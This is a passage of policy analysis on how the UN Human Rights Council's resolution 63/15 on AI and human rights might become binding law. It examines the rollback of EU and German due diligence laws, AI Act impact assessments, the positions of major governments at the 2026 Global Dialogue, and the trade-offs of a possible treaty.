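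In 2016 the German government set a voluntary target for half of all companies with more than 500 employees to have due diligence procedures by 2020. When it surveyed these companies, fewer than one in five had such procedures. Parliament passed a supply chain law in 2021, which applied from 2023 to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany and from 2024 to those with at least 1,000. A federal agency can fine the largest companies up to 2% of their turnover, but the law did not give victims a new right to sue.

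### The EU directive and the retreat

The EU's due diligence directive entered into force on 25 July 2024. A directive requires member states to pass national laws with a given content, so this one would have extended compulsory due diligence to all 27. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre called it a milestone but added that progress "proved to be fragile". In February 2025, the European Commission proposed cutting it back. *Directive (EU) 2026/470*, which made the cuts, gives "reducing reporting burdens and enhancing competitiveness" as reasons.

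| | Directive as adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and 450 million euros in turnover | 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages, 2027 to 2029 | July 2029 |
| Ceiling on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% |
| Victims' claims | A common EU rule on liability | National law |
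| Climate transition plan | Required | Deleted |

The EU postponed the deadline twice, by a year each time, as the Belgian law firm Eubelius explains in *Omnibus I package*. Under the 2024 text, companies above the new thresholds would have had to comply first, in 2027. They now have two more years, and thousands of smaller companies no longer have any duties under the directive.

The change to victims' claims may matter most. If a factory worker in Bangladesh sues a European clothing company in a European court, the judge will often have to apply the law of the place where the injury happened, which may offer the worker little. The 2024 directive required member states to ensure that their own liability rules applied anyway. The EU dropped that requirement along with the common liability rule, according to EUbusiness' *EU to reduce sustainability reporting requirements for companies*. Victims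 still have a right to full compensation if a company is liable under national law, the European Commission notes, but whether it is liable may now depend on the country. The German law firm Noerr notes in *CSDDD amending directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union* that the EU added a review clause on liability, so it could revisit the subject.

Germany retreated too. In September 2025 its cabinet approved a bill to abolish the supply chain law's reporting duty and keep fines only for serious violations. The federal agency soon stopped checking companies' reports, without waiting for parliament.

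Lawmakers can therefore reverse a standard's move into binding law, and fairly quickly. The EU adopted its directive 13 years after the Guiding Principles, then took less than two years to remove most of the companies from it. The reversal is only partial, because the very largest companies will still have binding duties. But companies below the thresholds are back to the Guiding Principles alone, unless a national law covers them.

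The directive would also have a limited effect on AI, because it covers a company's own operations, its suppliers and some of its distributors, but generally not what customers do with the product. A large AI developer would have to look into how a contractor in Nairobi treats the people who label its data, but generally not into how a police force uses the finished system. The Guiding Principles do cover customers' use. The UN General Assembly repeated the point in its resolution 78/213 on digital technologies, which refers to harm "directly linked" to companies' products by their business relationships, even where the companies did not contribute to it.

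### The OECD's definition of AI

Legislators have copied the OECD's definition of AI more faithfully than any other AI standard. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 as a non-binding recommendation. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wrote its own definition, based on a list of programming techniques. Critics said the list would soon be out of date and covered a good deal of ordinary statistics.

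Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, a month before the EU's negotiators reached a deal on the Act. The revised definition, which the Council of Europe's AI convention also uses, depends mainly on whether a system infers its output from its input. The main difference is that the EU includes the system's autonomy and its possible ability to adapt after deployment in the definition itself, while the OECD mentions them in a separate sentence. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a similar definition.

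A definition is easy to copy because it imposes no duties by itself. A shared definition also lets a company that sells in South Korea and the EU use one test to decide whether its product counts as AI. The two laws can still impose quite different duties on products that do.

### Impact assessments under the AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act is EU law's closest equivalent to the impact assessments in resolution 63/15. Before first using certain high-risk AI systems, an organisation must assess how they could affect people's fundamental rights. This duty applies even if the organisation bought the system from someone else, which fits the Guiding Principles well. Members of a UN expert group say in ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights* that "businesses cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities."

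Three kinds of organisation must do the assessment:

- public bodies
- private companies that provide public services
- banks and insurers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act does not require an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, although the Act classifies such software as high-risk. The article also exempts systems for running critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply.

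The organisation must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It must also describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how to complain. It then sends the results to the national regulator. For example, a welfare agency that wanted to use AI to decide who is fit for work would have to describe in advance what could happen to a claimant whose records the system confused with someone else's.

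Article 27's weakness is that it doesn't say how much risk is too much. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, five independent experts whom the Council appointed, complained in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) that there are "no clearly defined red lines" even after an assessment. The Act bans several uses of AI outright, as the experts mention, so the complaint is a little unfair to the Act as a whole. But if a system is not on the banned list, an agency could find serious risks, describe its precautions and go ahead.

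Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. Article 27 will now apply from 2 December 2027, the new date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding on benefits or loans. The new date for AI built into products like lifts and medical devices is 2 August 2028. Under the 2024 text, public authorities also had until August 2030 to bring systems they already used into line with the Act.

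The 16-month delay is much milder than what happened to the due diligence directive, because the EU kept the duty itself. But the EU had postponed two human rights laws for companies within about a year and a half, each time on the grounds of simplifying rules for business.

### What UNESCO's recommendation has changed

UNESCO's members, 193 states at the time, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, so it has the support of far more governments than the OECD's principles. It calls for impact assessments and human responsibility for decisions, and opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights thinks it can make national policies more consistent, but does not name any national law based on it.

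Chile is probably the best example of the UNESCO recommendation's influence. The government assessed its readiness for AI using a UNESCO method, and in May 2024 it updated its national AI policy and sent Congress a bill that draws on the recommendation. UNESCO helped put AI on the agenda and supplied some principles, but the bill's legal structure, which sorts AI systems into levels of risk from unacceptable downwards, comes from the EU.

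Chile has also used public purchasing terms, which need no new statute. To win a contract, an AI supplier must accept the public purchasing agency's standard tender terms, which call for statistical measures of fairness, an analysis of bias and extra protection for personal data. The EU published model clauses for the same purpose in 2023, and Rwanda plans purchasing guidelines and training for its officials. Purchasing terms are quick to write and cover exactly the systems that governments use on their own citizens, but a person harmed by such a system is not a party to the contract and usually cannot enforce it.

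The influence is harder to trace elsewhere. Peru passed an AI law in 2023 and then drafted rules under which people should be able to understand how a system affects them. UNESCO's recommendation and the OECD's principles both include this idea. A bill in the Philippines would have let people choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable, which sounds much more like the White House's 2022 blueprint. A Costa Rican bill would forbid AI decisions that discriminate against protected groups, but its sponsors had ChatGPT draft it, so nobody can be very confident which standard it came from.

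The Working Group sees a general shift from voluntary guidelines to binding rules. Some good evidence supports this, including the EU's and South Korea's laws, a 2023 Portuguese law that applies the ban on workplace discrimination to decisions made by algorithms, and New York City's requirement of independent bias audits for hiring software. But several of the group's other examples are bills, policies and draft guidance. It also counts more than 1,000 AI-related standards worldwide, and only a small fraction will ever become law.

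### What a legislature could take from resolution 63/15

Few phrases in the resolution could go into a statute unchanged. These are the likeliest candidates, from the preamble as the Institute for Ethics in AI summarises it:

| Idea in the resolution | Use in a statute | What legislators would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights due diligence and impact assessment | A duty for agencies and companies | Who must do it, when, who sees the result, and which risks rule a system out |
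| "Meaningful human oversight" | A condition for important decisions | The reviewer's training, time and power to overrule the system |
| "Transparency and explainability" | A duty to notify and give reasons | What the notice must contain, and any exception for trade secrets |
| "Access to effective remedies" | A right to complain | An authority, a deadline and the power to order payment |
| "Human dignity and human agency" | A statement of purpose | A separate rule for each practice that legislators want to stop |

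Due diligence and impact assessment are the most ready for use, because the Guiding Principles and article 27 already supply a method. Human oversight needs more drafting, because the resolution's phrase binds no one and is too vague for a judge to test compliance. A parliament might, for example, bar an agency from stopping a benefit on the advice of an AI system until a trained official with the power to overrule the system has examined the claim. A judge could tell whether the agency had obeyed that rule.

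On remedies, legislators would do better to borrow from the Working Group, which recommends requiring companies and public authorities to disprove AI-related harm, rather than requiring victims to prove it. This would help people like Nikolay Glukhin, who had no record of how the Moscow police had found him.

The resolution adds little for the EU, since the AI Act already covers most of these subjects in more detail. It is more useful in countries that are still writing their first AI law, and the six core group members outside the EU would be the obvious place to start. If Bangladesh required meaningful human oversight in its own law, that would do more to establish the principle than another resolution would.

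### Similar laws are not the same as global law

If 60 countries eventually adopted similar AI laws, companies would face binding rules in much of the world, and many might follow the strictest rules everywhere for simplicity. This would still not be global human rights law. The laws would create no obligations between states, each state could repeal its own by an ordinary vote, and they would count towards customary international law only if governments also accepted that international law required them.

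People in the other 130 or so countries would also have uneven protection. If the Kenyan office of a multinational keeps a safeguard that European law required elsewhere, its customers benefit, but they have no legal right to it. The AI Act mainly protects people in the EU, and the Working Group criticises it for allowing companies to export systems that it bans there. For example, a European company may not sell a French employer software that rates workers by reading their emotions, but the Act does not stop it from selling the same software to a factory in a country with no such rule.

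The countries without laws are likely to be those with the fewest regulators and the least say over the technology. The Working Group warns that states in the global South face different risks from AI and that discussions of regulation have not taken enough account of them. Kriebitz and Corrigan want a treaty partly because the existing rules are a patchwork and mostly Western. A treaty would bind only the states that ratify it. But a government that wanted to abandon its commitments would have to withdraw openly or violate its obligations to the other parties, rather than simply raise a threshold from 1,000 employees to 5,000.

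In a country that has ratified the Covenants but has no AI law, a woman whose benefit stopped because of a software error can still rely on those treaties. But she lacks the practical help that a good statute would give her: a notice that software was involved, an official who must look at her file again, and a regulator who can order the agency to pay.

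## Which governments would have to agree

Binding global AI law would require an agreement between governments, because similar national laws do not bind states to one another. A majority of the Human Rights Council could order a draft treaty, and African and Asian states hold 26 of its 47 seats. But states would have to ratify the treaty, someone would have to pay for the negotiations, and the treaty would have much less effect if the main AI powers ignored it. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, the European Union has the most detailed AI law, and developing countries have most of the votes.

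### The United States

The United States opposes global rules on AI. When the General Assembly launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the United States as the only country pushing back, and as sceptical even of voluntary agreements. Kratsios repeated his position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 22 September, President Trump told the Assembly that his country totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

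The reasons are mostly economic. Trump expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution and does not want to stifle its growth. Kratsios argued that bureaucracy and central control would spoil its benefits. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He spoke at a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI there. The United States is evidently willing to make international agreements that promote AI.

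American policy at home is consistent with this. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to powerful models, and it explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. A government that doesn't require its own developers to get permission is unlikely to accept a treaty that does. The United States may also resist limits on its own conduct. Another presidential document from June orders national security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

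Trump ended American participation in the Human Rights Council in February 2025, accusing it of protecting human rights abusers. The United States has also refused to take part in the Council's regular review of every state's record. Civil society groups quoted by ISHR call this non-cooperation "persistent" and want the Council to debate it.

A later president could take a different view. Under President Biden, the United States led the Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the signature still stands. Ratifying a treaty would be much harder than signing one, because ratification normally needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. The United States signed the economic and social Covenant in 1977 and has never ratified it.

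### China

China supports global rules on AI if the UN makes them. In September, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. At the first session of the Global Dialogue in July, Ambassador Jia Guide called the UN the "main channel" and wanted to concentrate on building countries' capacity to use AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026).

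Jia also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without being forced to take sides. The principle suits China commercially, since it wants other countries to choose Chinese AI. Participants in a July discussion at Brookings thought China had helped poorer countries more by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments. They were unimpressed by the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is setting up in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, few of them African and none Western, signed its founding agreement in July.

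Sovereignty is also the best reason to doubt that China would accept a strong human rights treaty. In July it submitted a position paper to the UN calling for equal AI sovereignty, according to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese government usually takes sovereignty to mean that outsiders should not judge how a state treats its own people, but making those judgments is the job of a human rights treaty body. China is willing to negotiate UN treaties and voted for the one on business. On AI it would probably push for a text about access and development, with little supervision.

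### The European Union

The EU wants binding rules based on human rights, and it already has some. At the Dialogue, Roberto Viola of the European Commission described the EU's approach as "grounded in international human rights law". In the text of his speech, the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he gave a partly commercial reason for this approach, arguing that AI innovation depends on adoption, which depends on trust.

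The European Union also worries that companies will exploit differences between countries' laws. In its *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from a preparatory session in May, the EU asks for compatible rules that build on "existing binding frameworks", with international law and human rights online as the minimum. It wants the Dialogue to build on initiatives including the Council of Europe's work, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*.

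The EU's support for a new UN treaty is less certain than its speeches suggest. It has ratified the AI convention, and a UN treaty might well be weaker. In November it opposed the Assembly committee's draft on AI governance. It also joined Pax Silica in June, along with Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, so it has some reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. If a UN negotiation began anyway, the EU would probably take part to protect its own rules.

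### India and the Group of 77

India prefers broad declarations to binding rules. It hosted the New Delhi summit where Kratsios spoke, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped more than 80 countries would endorse the summit's declaration, Common Dreams reported. The government's November 2025 AI guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a new AI law, to leave companies room to innovate. India has ratified both Covenants but does not let individuals complain to the committees that monitor them. A UN negotiation would at least meet its old objection to joining treaties it did not help write.

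India also belongs to the Group of 77, which has grown to 134 developing countries and often speaks jointly with China. The *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered at the Dialogue, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group asked for finance, training, technology transfer, fair access to data and infrastructure, and "policy space", meaning freedom for each government to choose its own policies.

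The G77 is open to international rules. Earlier in 2026, it argued that poorer countries would benefit from AI only if fair and inclusive frameworks governed it. Its members mainly fear depending on a few foreign suppliers. American models drew about 93% of visits to the main language model sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%, according to an analysis by the RAND think tank that Third World Network cites. A supplier's government can also cut off access. After the US government held up the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, many Pax Silica members wanted assurances that they could keep using American models, participants at Brookings said.

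The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, goes further in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), proposing that the data used to train AI be treated as a sovereign resource. Each country would control how others collect its data and would receive a fair share of the benefits. American companies would object strongly, and so might citizens who think their medical records belong to them rather than to the state.

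### What governments said in Geneva

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The three lawyers concluded that governments disagree about the need for a global approach based on human rights.

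The division is real, but counting references to human rights exaggerates it. Uruguay's delegation read out the Group of 77's statement, which left out human rights, but included them in its own statement. Japan has signed the AI convention. Three months later, the Council adopted resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights, and six of the eight states that wrote it also belong to the Group of 77.

The group's statement even endorses most of the same safeguards, calling transparency, accountability, human oversight, protection against bias and respect for international law "essential". It does not say that people can claim these safeguards from their governments. That is a large omission for anyone who wants a human rights treaty, but the shared safeguards give negotiators something to start from.

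The co-chairs were more optimistic. They listed human rights, particularly the protection of children, among four areas of "emerging convergence", according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the UN's digital technology office (ODET). But governments did not negotiate the co-chairs' summary, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that this reduces its political weight. The Dialogue also cannot produce binding results. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 41 countries, gave a clearer sign of support. Its members called for AI governance based on human rights law, Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports.

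### Why access is easier to support

Access to AI technology was the recurring theme in Geneva. Ayalew and colleagues thought it could produce commitments because it fits the UN's long-standing work on development. According to Brookings, governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations for the Dialogue, while nearly every other group ranked safety first.

Governments have clear reasons to prefer access. A health ministry benefits from computing power and trained staff, but it gains nothing obvious from a duty to explain its decisions and let patients contest them, and it has to pay for the staff who handle the complaints. Access also suits the suppliers, since China gains influence and American companies gain customers. Even Helberg could support it. The promise is also cheap so far, because the Group of 77 itself asked only for voluntary financing.

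Supporters of a treaty could propose that richer countries offer money and technology in return for poorer ones accepting duties on oversight and remedies. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked in a similar way. China and India stayed out at first because they did not want to bear the cost of replacing the banned chemicals. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to help developing countries pay, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

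UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI at the Dialogue, according to Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. The announcement doesn't itself provide money, though, and the ozone fund paid for changes that the treaty required. If rich countries provide the technology before duties are agreed, they will have little left to bargain with.

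### Red lines and guardrails

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for "red lines" on AI on 7 September. He warned that AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity", as Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026) reported. In 2021, his office called for bans on AI that cannot comply with human rights law and a halt to the sale of high-risk systems.

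Arete News reported that Türk directed his call at the governments involved in making AI. These governments are far fewer than the UN's 193 members, and a smaller group can sometimes reach an agreement that the full membership cannot. But the group would have to include the United States, which had rejected global control of AI before Türk spoke and rejected it again two weeks later.

The United States has been more willing to hold bilateral talks with China. In May the two countries said they would work together on guardrails for AI, though few details had emerged by mid-June, according to The Next Web (2026). In September they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said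 they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe them, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of that promise in written statements from the talks.

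Deals between two rivals have sometimes grown into treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, and it opened for signature the next year. But both had an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. The United States and China may share an interest in preventing accidents and keeping control of powerful AI systems. Neither has much reason to ask the other how its police use face recognition, so the talks are more likely to lead towards a safety agreement than a human rights treaty.

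### The vote on human rights defenders

In November, UN members approved a resolution on human rights defenders and new technologies by 167 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. The Norwegian-led text covers unlawful surveillance, abuse through technology and governments that pursue their critics abroad. It also calls for more accountability from governments and technology companies, according to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026). Every UN member belongs to the General Assembly's human rights committee, where the vote took place, so the result is good evidence of what governments will accept on a subject that resolution 63/15 mostly leaves out.

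The resolution had far broader support than the AI governance draft that divided governments in the same month. To agree on a treaty, governments would also have to settle the dispute over who should make the rules, which was behind the vote on that draft.

The defenders resolution is also weak evidence that states want to be legally bound. It builds on the General Assembly's 1998 declaration on human rights defenders, which governments adopted by consensus but have not turned into a treaty in 28 years. A government that tapped journalists' phones could vote for the resolution and continue tapping them.

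### Autonomous weapons: a test of appetite

States came closer to negotiating binding rules on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting them at a conference in Geneva in November. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to hold two more years of talks but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Campaigners also blamed the United States.

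The final text asks states to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. "Elaborate" is the usual verb in a drafting mandate, but this accord may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement".

Campaigners said most countries at the conference supported work towards an AI treaty, so the conference does not show that governments don't want one. It was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government could block the rest. In the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly, members can outvote an opponent. Weapons are also harder to agree on than most subjects, because a country that gives them up may have to fight one that has not.

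A majority vote can start a negotiation, but it cannot make Russia or the United States ratify the result. Both would have the same objections to strict limits on military or police AI in any forum. Supporters of a ban could leave the forum that requires consensus and write a treaty among themselves. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s, and their 1997 treaty now has about 160 parties, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

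### A UN short of money and a leader

The UN is badly placed to host a large new negotiation. The United States is responsible for 22% of its regular budget, and the Trump administration's funding cuts have seriously strained its finances. The High Commissioner's office, which would normally have to support a drafting group on human rights, is already overstretched. Governments that support the treaty could make voluntary contributions, and a group that meets for two weeks a year is not very expensive. But a government that dislikes the treaty can now oppose a mandate because of its cost, without attacking human rights.

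It is also unclear who will lead the UN after Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. The Security Council must recommend his successor, and each of its five permanent members has a veto. By early December it had held ten informal secret ballots without a result, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the latest one with 11 of the 15 members in favour, but two permanent members were among the four against her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour, with only one permanent member against. Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, the UN ambassador of Guyana, one of the states that wrote resolution 63/15, also had eight.

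Officials were planning for an acting Secretary-General or an extension of Guterres's term, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). Hickok and colleagues consider the choice of the next Secretary-General critical for AI, because Guterres started much of the UN's work on it and a successor could let it lapse. Their concern is reasonable for the new fund and the Dialogue. But a Secretary-General has no vote on a treaty and can only call meetings, make proposals and embarrass governments. Guterres campaigned hard for rules on autonomous weapons but did not secure them by the deadline he had set.

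An acting chief would have even less influence, and several important meetings on AI are due in 2027. The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May. Its mandate covers only that session, so the Assembly will have to decide whether to continue it. The Council's discussion and the next global AI summit follow in Geneva in June. None of these meetings is set up to open treaty negotiations, but supporters could use them to find out which governments would vote for a negotiating mandate and what the others would want in exchange.

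### Many parties or strong rules?

Governments that want a treaty will probably have to choose between a weak text that most states could join and a strong one with far fewer parties. The weak text might commit 150 states to taking "appropriate measures" on AI, while the strong one might commit 40 states to telling people when AI has helped to decide their case, letting them challenge the decision before a trained official, and allowing complaints to an independent committee.

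The weak treaty has more advantages than campaigners usually admit. It would give governments a common vocabulary and a regular meeting, they could add stricter protocols later, and it might attract China and India. But it would be vague, which is also the AI convention's main weakness, and it might do nothing for a woman whose benefit stopped because of a software error.

Some treaties lose more than others when countries stay out, depending on whose conduct they regulate. A disarmament treaty protects a country poorly if its enemy has not joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recently left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which was never bound by it. Human rights promises mostly don't have this problem. If Nepal agrees to let its citizens challenge automated decisions, they benefit and Nepal is no less safe, even if the United States never ratifies a treaty.

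A strong treaty with few parties would be less effective against companies. A developer in California or Hangzhou could ignore it, except when selling in the countries that had joined. Those countries could require documentation and testing from their suppliers, but countries with small markets would have trouble insisting on them. Suppliers would probably comply if the 40 parties included the EU, but some might stop selling to the parties if all 40 were small countries.

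The strong treaty looks better for regulating how governments themselves use AI, and more countries can join it later. The Convention against Torture needed only 20 parties to enter into force in 1987 and now has more than 170. Rules for AI developers need more countries to take part, particularly the United States and China, which have most of the developers. It may be wiser to leave those rules to a separate protocol than to weaken the whole treaty while waiting for those two countries.

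Which states joined would matter as much as how many. A treaty with forty mostly European parties would duplicate the AI convention and leave out most of the states that wrote resolution 63/15. To bring in Bangladesh, Egypt or Kenya, the richer parties would have to offer the finance and technology that the Group of 77 asked for in July. That would be expensive, but the EU, Japan and Canada could start paying for it without American agreement.
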